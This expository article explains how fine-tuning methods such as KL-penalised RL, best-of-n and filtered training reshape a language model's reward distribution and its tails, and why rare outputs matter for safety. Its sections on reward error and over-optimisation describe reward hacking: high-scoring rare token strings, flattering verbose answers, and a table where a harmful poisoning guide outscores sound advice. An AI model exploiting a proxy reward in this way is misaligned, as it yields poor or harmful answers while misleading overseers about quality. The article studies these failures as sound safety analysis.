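# How fine-tuning changes the distribution of reward in language models, and why its tails matter for safety

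## Reward as a distribution, and three different tails

Fine-tuning is further training that turns a language model pretrained on large amounts of text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers often steer this training with a reward, a number that scores how good a response is, and usually judge the result by the average reward. But a language model samples each answer at random, so ten thousand runs of the same prompt may produce thousands of ordinary answers, a few brilliant ones and one or two dangerous ones. The average carries little information about these rare answers, which can matter most to a programmer who draws a hundred samples and keeps the best, or to a company responsible for what its model tells millions of users.

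### From responses to scores

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model produces that answer one time in a hundred.

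A scoring function attaches a number to each response. Because the responses are random, their scores are too, so the model and the scoring function together define a reward distribution. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in this role as a generative model over rewards. If the scoring function always gives the same response the same score, all the spread comes from the model's sampling. The shape still depends on both parts, because a different scoring function yields a different reward distribution even if the model is unchanged.

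### The training stages and best-of-n

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic three-stage recipe. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, the starting point against which developers measure later change.

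Good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tact or safety have no single correct example. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore next train a reward model, typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that returns a single number. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

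That formula depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons can identify only those differences, as Liu and colleagues stress. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A raw score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself. A 4 on one prompt also need not mean the same as a 4 on another, so it is natural to study the reward distribution for a single prompt.

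In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

where β sets the weight of the penalty and KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved. The exact optimum of this objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalises, an operation known as exponential tilting. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in 2026. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of correctness can replace the reward model.

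Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. The procedure still has its own output distribution, so researchers can measure its KL divergence from the reference model and compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

### Proxy reward, true utility and reward error

The number that training or selection optimises is a proxy reward. It stands in for true utility, the quality that people actually want from a response. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the relation as

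U = V + X,

with U the proxy reward, V the true utility and X the reward error. On its own the equation is bookkeeping, since X is just whatever remains after one subtracts V from U. The substance lies in further assumptions about how large X can get, how often it gets that large, and whether it is independent of V. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice.

Reward error has ordinary causes, such as too little comparison data and the biases of the people who compare answers. Lambert mentions verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. If one answer has V = 3 and X = 0 and another has V = 1 and X = 3, best-of-two keeps the second, worse answer because its proxy reward U is 4 rather than 3. Optimising for high U favours high X as much as high V. Researchers call it over-optimisation when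 proxy reward keeps rising while true utility stalls or falls.

### Mean, quantile and tail probability

Three summaries of a reward distribution come up often. The mean is the average score. The quantile at level p is the smallest score such that at least a fraction p of responses fall at or below it. The 99th percentile, for example, is the quantile at level 0.99. The tail probability P(r > t) is the chance that one sampled response scores above a threshold t.

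For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under the curve of tail probabilities:

mean of r = ∫₀¹ P(r > t) dt.

This holds because a response with a score of 0.7, for example, clears every threshold between 0 and 0.7, a range whose length equals its score. The mean score is therefore the average length of this range across responses. Each threshold t contributes to that average in proportion to the fraction of responses that clear it, P(r > t).

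In an invented example, a steady model scores 0.4 on half of its answers and 0.6 on the other half, while an erratic model scores 0.5 on 98% of its answers, 1 on 1% and 0 on the remaining 1%. The steady model's tail curve is 1 up to a threshold of 0.4 and 0.5 from there to 0.6, so the area under it is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The erratic model's tail curve is 0.99 up to 0.5 and 0.01 from there to 1, so the area under it is 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5.

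| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90th percentile | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a score above 0.9 | 0 | 1% |
| Chance of a score below 0.1 | 0 | 1% |
| Expected best of 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Expected best of 100 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The steady model is ahead with two samples, and the erratic one is ahead from 23 samples onwards. The table also shows that the mean has little to do with which model is ahead. All of the erratic model's perfect answers lie in the part of its curve above 0.5, which has an area of only 0.005. A training run that turned every perfect answer into a 0.5 would therefore lower the mean only from 0.5 to 0.495, which is easy to miss, but would remove nearly all the benefit of drawing a hundred samples. The mean is just as insensitive to the 1% of answers that score zero, which come to 10,000 a day if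 the model gives a million answers a day.

### KL divergence with two outcomes

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence of P from Q is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. In fine-tuning, P is normally the new model's distribution and Q the reference model's.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model 50% of the time. If we count only right and wrong as outcomes, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.368 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, though practitioners often call it one.

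The formula weights each logarithm by the new model's probability, so changes to rare outcomes add little to the KL divergence. Raising an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold increase, gives a divergence of about 0.082 nats if the other responses keep their relative proportions. Raising it from 10% to 50% gives a divergence more than six times as large. Rare outputs can therefore become much more common even when the KL divergence is small.

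### Light and heavy tails

Distributions differ greatly in how fast their extreme values become rare. The standard normal distribution and the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom are both bell-shaped and symmetric around zero. The chance of a value above 2 is 2.3% for the normal and 7.0% for the Student-t, about three times as high. The chance of a value above 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ for the normal and about 0.0011, or one in 940, for the Student-t. The Student-t's larger spread explains only a small part of that gap, because its chance of a value more than ten of its own standard deviations above zero is still about one in 4,800.

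The tails differ in how fast they decay. Far enough out, each doubling of the threshold divides the Student-t's tail probability by about 8. The normal's tail shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2), which is faster than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s > 0 however small. This means the tail eventually lies above every exponential curve that decays to zero. The Student-t meets this condition, but the normal does not and so counts as light-tailed.

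No real reward model can be strictly heavy-tailed in this sense, because a finite context window allows only finitely many texts and the scores therefore have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. Heavy-tailed reward error makes possible what they call catastrophic Goodhart, where proxy reward grows without limit and true utility ends up no higher than the reference model's.

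Researchers use "heavy tail" loosely, though. Ramasubramanian and colleagues describe growing a "heavy high-reward tail" for scores between 0 and 1. Bounded scores can't have a heavy tail by the definition above, so the phrase just means more probability near 1.

### Three things called "the tail"

Researchers use "tail" to mean the extreme scores of a model's answers, the extreme errors of a reward model, or rare harmful outputs. These are different quantities, and each requires different evidence to measure.

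The tail of the score distribution is defined for a particular model, prompt and scoring function. Its upper end determines coverage, the probability that the model still assigns to rare high-reward answers. This upper end is reflected in how fast the best-of-n score rises as n grows. Measuring the tail requires only many samples and their scores.

The tail of reward errors is the tail of X, usually over responses drawn from the reference model. Scores alone don't determine its shape, because a very high U may come from a very high V, a very high X or a combination of the two. Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence that the errors are also light-tailed, but note that exceptions are mathematically possible. Measuring X itself requires establishing the true quality of the responses independently of their scores.

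The tail of rare harmful outputs can be defined without a reward. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that labels each response harmful or not, and defines query risk as the probability that one sampled response to a given prompt is harmful. This is separate from the distribution of prompts. An average harm rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt carries that risk, or that one prompt in 10,000 always gets a harmful response and the rest never do. Most safety evaluations search widely over prompts, including adversarial ones, but draw only one or a few responses to each, so a prompt with a small query risk usually passes as safe. Yet at a million queries a day, even a risk of one in a million per query leads to one harmful output a day on average.

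The three tails can differ. Suppose a user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks how to make it stop, and most answers score between −2 and 2.

| Response | Proxy reward U | True utility V | Reward error X | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice on talking to the neighbour and reporting noise | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| A string of rare tokens that happens to score well | 5 | −1 | 6 | No |
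| A friendly, well-organised guide to poisoning the dog | 4 | −6 | 10 | Yes |
| Ordinary advice with a sedative dose that would kill the dog | 0 | −7 | 7 | Yes |
| Insults and threats | −4 | −5 | 1 | Yes |

The poisoning guide is in all three tails because it has an extreme score, has an extreme error, and is harmful. Reinforcement learning on this reward would make it more common, and best-of-n would pick it over any ordinary answer. The insults are also harmful, but they have the lowest scores and hardly any error, so the same training would suppress them. The answer with the lethal dose may be the most awkward case, because its score is average and anyone who looks only at the extremes of the reward distribution will miss it.

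Harmful answers could realistically score high wherever the reward tracks something other than harm. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) took its reward from a judge that predicts user satisfaction. In a regression on the models' responses, cautions and plain refusals lowered the reward in every training environment, and referring the user to a professional lowered it in two of them. Responses could also gain reward harmlessly, for instance by asking the user a question, so the reward allowed harmful behaviour but did not require it. The regression covers only the responses those models produced, so it does not show how the judge would score others.

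Reward models trained for general use differ in how they score compliance with harmful-looking queries. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) paired each query with five responses, from flat refusal to full compliance, and scored them with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. On 440 queries that look harmful on the surface, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever motive the user gave, even a malicious one, while the other three ranked it lower. This is only suggestive, because those queries can be harmless in the right context and the study defined full compliance as keeping to ethical standards, so the top-ranked answers were not necessarily dangerous. Still, a response at the top of one reward model's range can be well down another's, even though any harm it does is the same.

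## What each training objective does to the distribution of reward

The training objective and the shape of the reference model's scores determine whether fine-tuning moves the whole distribution of reward or only its tails. At the exact optimum of KL-penalised training, a normal distribution of scores shifts up without changing shape, an exponential distribution stretches, and bounded scores pile up at their maximum. Best-of-n and fine-tuning on filtered samples reshape the same scores differently, even at the same KL divergence. These results are derived for a given reward, so they do not show whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

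### From the KL penalty to exponential tilting

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to response y, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. In these symbols, the KL-penalised objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to get

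π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

β ln Z − β × KL divergence of π from π*.

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a similar proof under the single condition that Z is finite.

Suppose a model gives a dull answer 90% of the time, a good one 9% and an excellent one 1%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, tilting multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1. The products sum to 1.35, and dividing each by that sum gives new probabilities of 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 403, and the probability of an excellent answer reaches 72%.

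Responses with the same score get the same multiplier. Tilting therefore leaves the mix of responses at each score alone and acts directly on the reward distribution, multiplying its density at score r by exp(r/β)/Z. As β varies, the tilted distributions trace out the highest average reward available at each KL divergence, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out. (That paper and several others use β for the reciprocal of the penalty weight, so a large β there means a weak penalty.)

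### Normal, exponential and bounded scores

Suppose first that the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying this density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution, with mean μ + σ²/β and the same standard deviation, so every quantile shifts up by σ²/β.

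The KL divergence of the shifted distribution is σ²/(2β²), so the average reward rises by σ√(2 × KL). Doubling the gain therefore requires four times the KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no algorithm can gain more reward for the same KL divergence unless the reference model's reward distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

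Exponential scores have such tails. For example, the density exp(−r) for r ≥ 0 has a mean of 1, and tilting makes it proportional to exp(−(1 − 1/β)r). For β > 1, this is another exponential distribution, with mean β/(β − 1). Tilting here multiplies every quantile by β/(β − 1) instead of adding the same amount to each, so the highest scores increase the most. The mean is 2 at β = 2 and 11 at β = 1.1. At β = 1 the tilted density no longer decays, so Z is infinite and there is no optimum, because shifting probability to still higher scores always improves the objective. With heavy tails this happens at every β, which is one reason heavy-tailed reward error is dangerous.

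A real language model's scores have a maximum, so Z is always finite, but the tilted distribution can still concentrate near that maximum. Cutting the exponential distribution off at a score of 20 removes only two billionths of its probability. The tilted mean is still 2 at β = 2, but at β = 0.8 the tilted density keeps rising up to the maximum score and the mean is 16.1. About 92% of the tilted model's answers then score above 10, compared with one in 22,000 from the reference model.

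If scores are bounded and start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted density rises as the score approaches 1, and for small β the mean score is about 1 − β. At β = 0.1 the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 to 0.10. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact KL divergence for this case, which is 1.30 nats at β = 0.1. For small β it is close to ln(1/β) − 1, so each halving of the mean's distance from 1 adds about 0.69 nats.

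Ramasubramanian and colleagues describe ordinary expected-reward training as shifting the reward distribution and sharpening it around its mean. Tilting also shifts and narrows a distribution of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so narrowing alone is not evidence that training has missed its theoretical optimum.

With a pass-or-fail check, each score is 0 or 1, and raising the share of correct answers from 10% to 50% takes β = 0.455. The probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, so a rare correct solution stays just as rare relative to common ones.

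### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

Let f(r) be the density of the reference model's scores and F(r) the fraction of its samples that score at or below r. All n samples score at or below r with probability F(r)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the best score:

n F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ f(r).

Best-of-n multiplies the original density by n F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. This multiplier is close to zero for the worst responses and approaches n for the best, so no response can become more than n times as likely as it was originally. The multiplier for tilting grows with the score without any such limit. Mroueh shows that best-of-n never lowers any quantile of the reward distribution.

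To find the KL divergence, replace each score by its rank u = F(r), which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the reference model if the scores are continuous. Then

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 2.00 for n = 19, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound for language models, though many papers had treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. When n is large, the samples almost always include the better output, so drawing more changes almost nothing. The KL divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

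The bound is close to the true divergence when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. If all responses have different scores and none has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the bound overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.02 nats. Mroueh proves that the bound equals the divergence when there are infinitely many responses, each has a different score, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

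So the formula is a good approximation for long free-form text with a fine-grained reward, but a poor one for short answers. It also fails for pass-or-fail rewards, however long the text, because all the correct responses tie. If 10% of a model's samples are correct, the KL divergence from best-of-n cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

Developers can also sample from the reference model, discard responses that score below a chosen threshold, and do supervised fine-tuning on the rest. If the model learned the distribution of the remaining responses perfectly, it would never produce a response below the threshold, and it would produce each remaining response 1/q times as often as the reference model does, where q is the fraction of samples kept. This increase is the same for a response that barely passes and for the best one. The distribution's KL divergence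 from the reference model would be exactly ln(1/q) nats.

In practice, the kinds of answers that the filter removes become rarer but not impossible, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability. How rare they become depends on how well the model generalises from the answers that the filter keeps, which the threshold does not determine.

Training a model to copy selected samples can also be a poor way to reach a target distribution. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Supervised training on best-of-n winners failed to reach high rewards at a low KL divergence. Reinforcement learning that explicitly minimised the divergence from the best-of-n distribution came much closer to best-of-n's performance.

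### Four ways to spend two nats

Suppose the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of these four changes moves the distribution 2 nats from the reference.

- **Tilting** with β = 0.5 costs 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2 nats and moves the mean to 2.
- **Best-of-19** costs ln 19 − 18/19 = 2.944 − 0.947 = 1.997 nats. The expected maximum of 19 standard normal draws is 1.84.
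- **A cut-off** that keeps the top 13.5% costs ln(1/0.135) = 2 nats. It keeps scores above 1.10, and their mean is the normal density at the threshold divided by the fraction kept, 0.2175/0.1353 = 1.61.
- **A mixture** draws half of all answers from the top 0.46%, which means scores above 2.60, and half from the other 99.54%. It costs 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.0046) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9954) = 2.344 − 0.344 = 2 nats. The two halves average 2.92 and −0.01, so the overall mean is 1.45.

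| | Mean | 10th percentile | Chance of a score above 3 | Chance of a score below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | −1.28 | 0.13% | 0.00135 |
| Tilting | 2.00 | 0.72 | 16% | 0.0000003 |
| Best-of-19 | 1.84 | 1.20 | 2.5% | about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| Top 13.5% only | 1.61 | 1.17 | 1.0% | 0 |
| Half from the top 0.46% | 1.45 | −0.84 | 15% | 0.0007 |

The means differ by little more than half a point, but the lower tails differ greatly. In a million answers, the mixture produces about 680 that score below −3, while tilting produces fewer than one on average. Beirami and colleagues note that researchers usually compare methods by plotting average reward against KL divergence. These two measures limit the lower tail only very loosely.

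Tilting multiplies the density at a score of −3 by exp(−8), or about 1/3,000. The mixture multiplies the density at every score below 2.60 by about one half, whether the answer is mediocre or terrible. Terrible answers contribute little to the KL divergence because they were rare to begin with. At a score of 3, the multiplier is about 109 for the mixture and 55 for tilting, against just under 19 for best-of-19 and 7.4 for the cut-off. So the two methods here that leave the fewest terrible answers, best-of-19 and the cut-off, also increase the density of the very best answers least.

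No standard algorithm is designed to produce the mixture, but a model could end up near it by learning a trick that works on half of its attempts and leaves the other half as they were. The resulting KL divergence from the reference model depends on how unlikely the favoured answers were before. Kwa and colleagues show that it is about α ln(α/q) when a model produces one particular output a fraction α of the time and the reference model does so with a much smaller probability q. They searched for token strings that a reward model scores highly and found one with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama 2 chat model. Using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and barely raise the average reward.

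### Rescaling the reward

Applying an increasing function to the reward preserves the ranking of responses. Best-of-n depends only on that ranking, so it selects the same responses as before. Tilting can give a different result because it depends on the size of the differences between rewards. Doubling every reward, for instance, has the same effect as halving β. In the normal example, this would move the mean from 2 to 4 and raise the KL divergence from 2 nats to 8.

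Non-linear rescaling of the reward also changes the shape of the resulting distribution. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that people would prefer to a fixed reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. On the usual Bradley–Terry scale their rewards differ by about 2.3, so with β = 1 tilting multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. The paper proposes using the logarithm of the preference probability as the reward instead, which cuts the factor to about 1.01 (0.999/0.99). If the reference answer is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

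"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" uses a transformed reward that is roughly linear below the reference answer and flattens out above it, so training focuses more on improving weak answers. In experiments training a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and for harmlessness, the transformed reward gave better win rates than the raw reward at a given KL divergence. The helpfulness experiments set the reference level at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores. Choosing that level means deciding which part of the distribution to improve, which the ranking of the responses does not determine.

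For continuous scores, best-of-n is exactly equivalent to tilting with a rescaled reward. Its multiplier, n F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, equals n exp((n − 1) ln F(r)), which is the multiplier for tilting with reward ln F(r) and β = 1/(n − 1). Here F(r) is the fraction of reference samples that a response beats. The rescaled reward is −6.9 at the 0.1th percentile, −0.69 at the median, −0.01 at the 99th percentile and −0.001 at the 99.9th. Best-of-n therefore makes bad answers much less likely but hardly distinguishes between excellent ones, which is the pattern in the table.

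Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this connection to argue that best-of-n gives the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, the chance of beating a fresh sample from the reference model. The exact optimum for win rate tilts by F(r) rather than its logarithm, but the difference is negligible. At the KL divergence of best-of-19, the optimum wins 95.01% of comparisons and best-of-19 wins 95.00%. Tilting by the raw reward is best for the average score instead, so which method is better depends on whether it matters how much a response wins by.

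### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The tilted optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. On this reading, the KL penalty is part of the definition of the target distribution rather than an addition to keep training stable.

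One way to sample exactly from the tilted distribution is to draw a response from the reference model, accept it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and draw again if it is rejected. With β = 1, a response with the maximum reward is always accepted, and one that scores 3 points lower is accepted 5% of the time. Filtering at a fixed threshold is the same procedure with acceptance probabilities of only 0 and 1. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution gives zero probability to any text with a curse word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

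On this view, fine-tuning can go wrong because the reward defines a bad target or because training approximates a good target poorly. More optimisation helps only with the second problem.

Korbak and colleagues also explain that, without the penalty, the optimal model gives the highest-scoring response every time, because any probability on a lower-scoring one reduces the average reward. If several responses tie for the highest score, the model can divide its answers among them in any way without changing the average reward. In the earlier example of dull, good and excellent answers, a β of 0.1 already leaves only about two answers in 100 million that are not the excellent one. This collapse can happen even when the reward is accurate and exploration is good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to collapse to the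 expected-return objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for giving users only the single best answer in translation or summarisation. But they argue that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor. I find the first argument stronger, since the most likely output need not be the highest-scoring one.

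The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty but doesn't show that the reference model is a good prior, and a model trained on internet text may well not be one. Korbak and colleagues also mention that, in experiments, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, which their account did not explain. Tilting produces exactly this curve when scores are normally distributed, but the match is weak evidence that training follows the tilted optimum, because *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which best-of-n follows a similar curve.

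The penalty also limits how far training can suppress an output that has some probability under the prior. Huang points out in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model* that, with finite rewards, the tilted optimum makes unwanted outputs rarer but never impossible. Suppose an unwanted answer scores 5 points below the acceptable one and β = 1. Tilting then divides the unwanted answer's odds by exp(5), or about 148. If those odds were 1,000 to 1 on some unusual prompt, they are still about 6.7 to 1 after tilting, and the model gives the unwanted answer 87% of the time.

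### Where real training departs from the optimum

Training adjusts a finite network using a finite number of samples and stops before it reaches the tilted distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that the model's objective value falls short of the best possible value by exactly the penalty weight times the model's KL divergence from the tilted distribution.

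Large errors in the tails barely affect this gap. In the normal example with β = 0.5, the best possible value is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a trained model matches the tilted optimum except that 0.1% of its answers score below −3, about 3,500 times the optimal rate, its objective falls by less than 0.004. A model that never gives the top 1% of answers in the tilted distribution, but otherwise matches it, loses only about 0.005. A model can therefore come very close to the best objective value and still get both tails badly wrong, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained models keep their rare best answers.

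The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen threshold. A model whose training is stopped early need not lie on the tilted curve, even if its KL divergence is the same.

A small average KL divergence can hide large changes on a few prompts. Under tilting with normal scores, the KL divergence on a prompt is σ²/(2β²), so a single β changes the model most on prompts where the scores vary most. Suppose β = 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1 on 99% of prompts and 4 on the other 1%. The model hardly changes on most prompts, and the average KL divergence is only 0.085 nats. But on the 1%, the divergence is 8 nats and the whole reward distribution moves up by four standard deviations. Wang and colleagues describe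 the opposite problem as underfitting, where reward does not improve at all on some prompts.

Change can be just as concentrated within a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5 32B before and after reinforcement learning, on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The distributions were almost the same at most token positions and changed substantially at only a small share. Changes were more widespread under DAPO, which has no KL penalty, than under SimpleRL, the other training method tested. The two methods also differ in how tightly they limit each update, so the missing penalty may not be the whole explanation. In a separate comparison on a 7B model, tighter limits on updates left more positions nearly unchanged but made the largest changes larger.

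## Whether training loses a model's rare best answers

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt, but in many experiments it also makes the model less likely to find any correct answer in a few hundred attempts. Exponential tilting does not explain this decline, because at the tilted optimum every correct answer is more likely than before. A more likely cause is that training uses small samples, in which rare correct answers seldom appear. Several methods from 2026 reduce the decline, and some produce models that are more likely to find a correct answer in many attempts than the models they started from.

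### Pass@k and the expected best of k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and researchers average this over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while a second model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first model scores higher on pass@1, 50% to 10%. With 50 attempts per problem, the first model still solves only half the problems, while the second solves 99.5%.

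For graded scores between 0 and 1, the counterpart is the expected best of k, the average of the highest score among k samples. The best sample fails to clear a threshold t only if all k samples fail to, so

expected best of k = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − P(r > t))ᵏ] dt.

At k = 1 this is the mean. If one answer in 100 scores above a threshold, the integrand at that threshold is 0.01 for k = 1 and 0.63 for k = 100, so rare high scores affect the measure much more at k = 100 than they affect the mean.

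### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

Early evidence concerned variety rather than correctness. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, once after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference.

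Training is supposed to remove bad summaries, so less variety isn't necessarily a loss. These measures can't show whether the lost summaries were good or bad.

Pass@k can show whether training loses a model's rare correct answers, because it counts only correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to compare base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions scored higher at k = 1, when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its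 trained version at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in code and visual reasoning, although the starting models for code had already had some fine-tuning.

Yue and colleagues also followed one training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Success rates on individual problems show how both can happen. On Minerva, a trained 7-billion-parameter model had more problems with a success rate near 1 than its base model did, but also more with a success rate of 0.

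Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' lead. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and for 23 of the trained model's 25. Greater randomness does not fully explain the lead either. The base model still led when the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's.

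The paper also concludes that this kind of training adds no fundamentally new reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. The base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved, but not every one. The analysis showing that the base model would readily produce the trained model's answers used two competition problems, with 16 responses from each model.

### Evidence that training also adds solutions

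Other researchers replied that reinforcement learning can add solutions if it runs longer, starts from a different point or focuses on different problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

The largest experiment partly supports this view. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with one trillion parameters. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve more problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which it solves those problems more reliably. Their set-up favours discovery in two ways. Every sampled token contributes to the update, including unlikely ones that a standard rule would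 often ignore. They also replace the reference model in the KL penalty every 400 steps, so the penalty does not keep pulling the model back towards its starting point.

Longer training can also make a model lose rare correct answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

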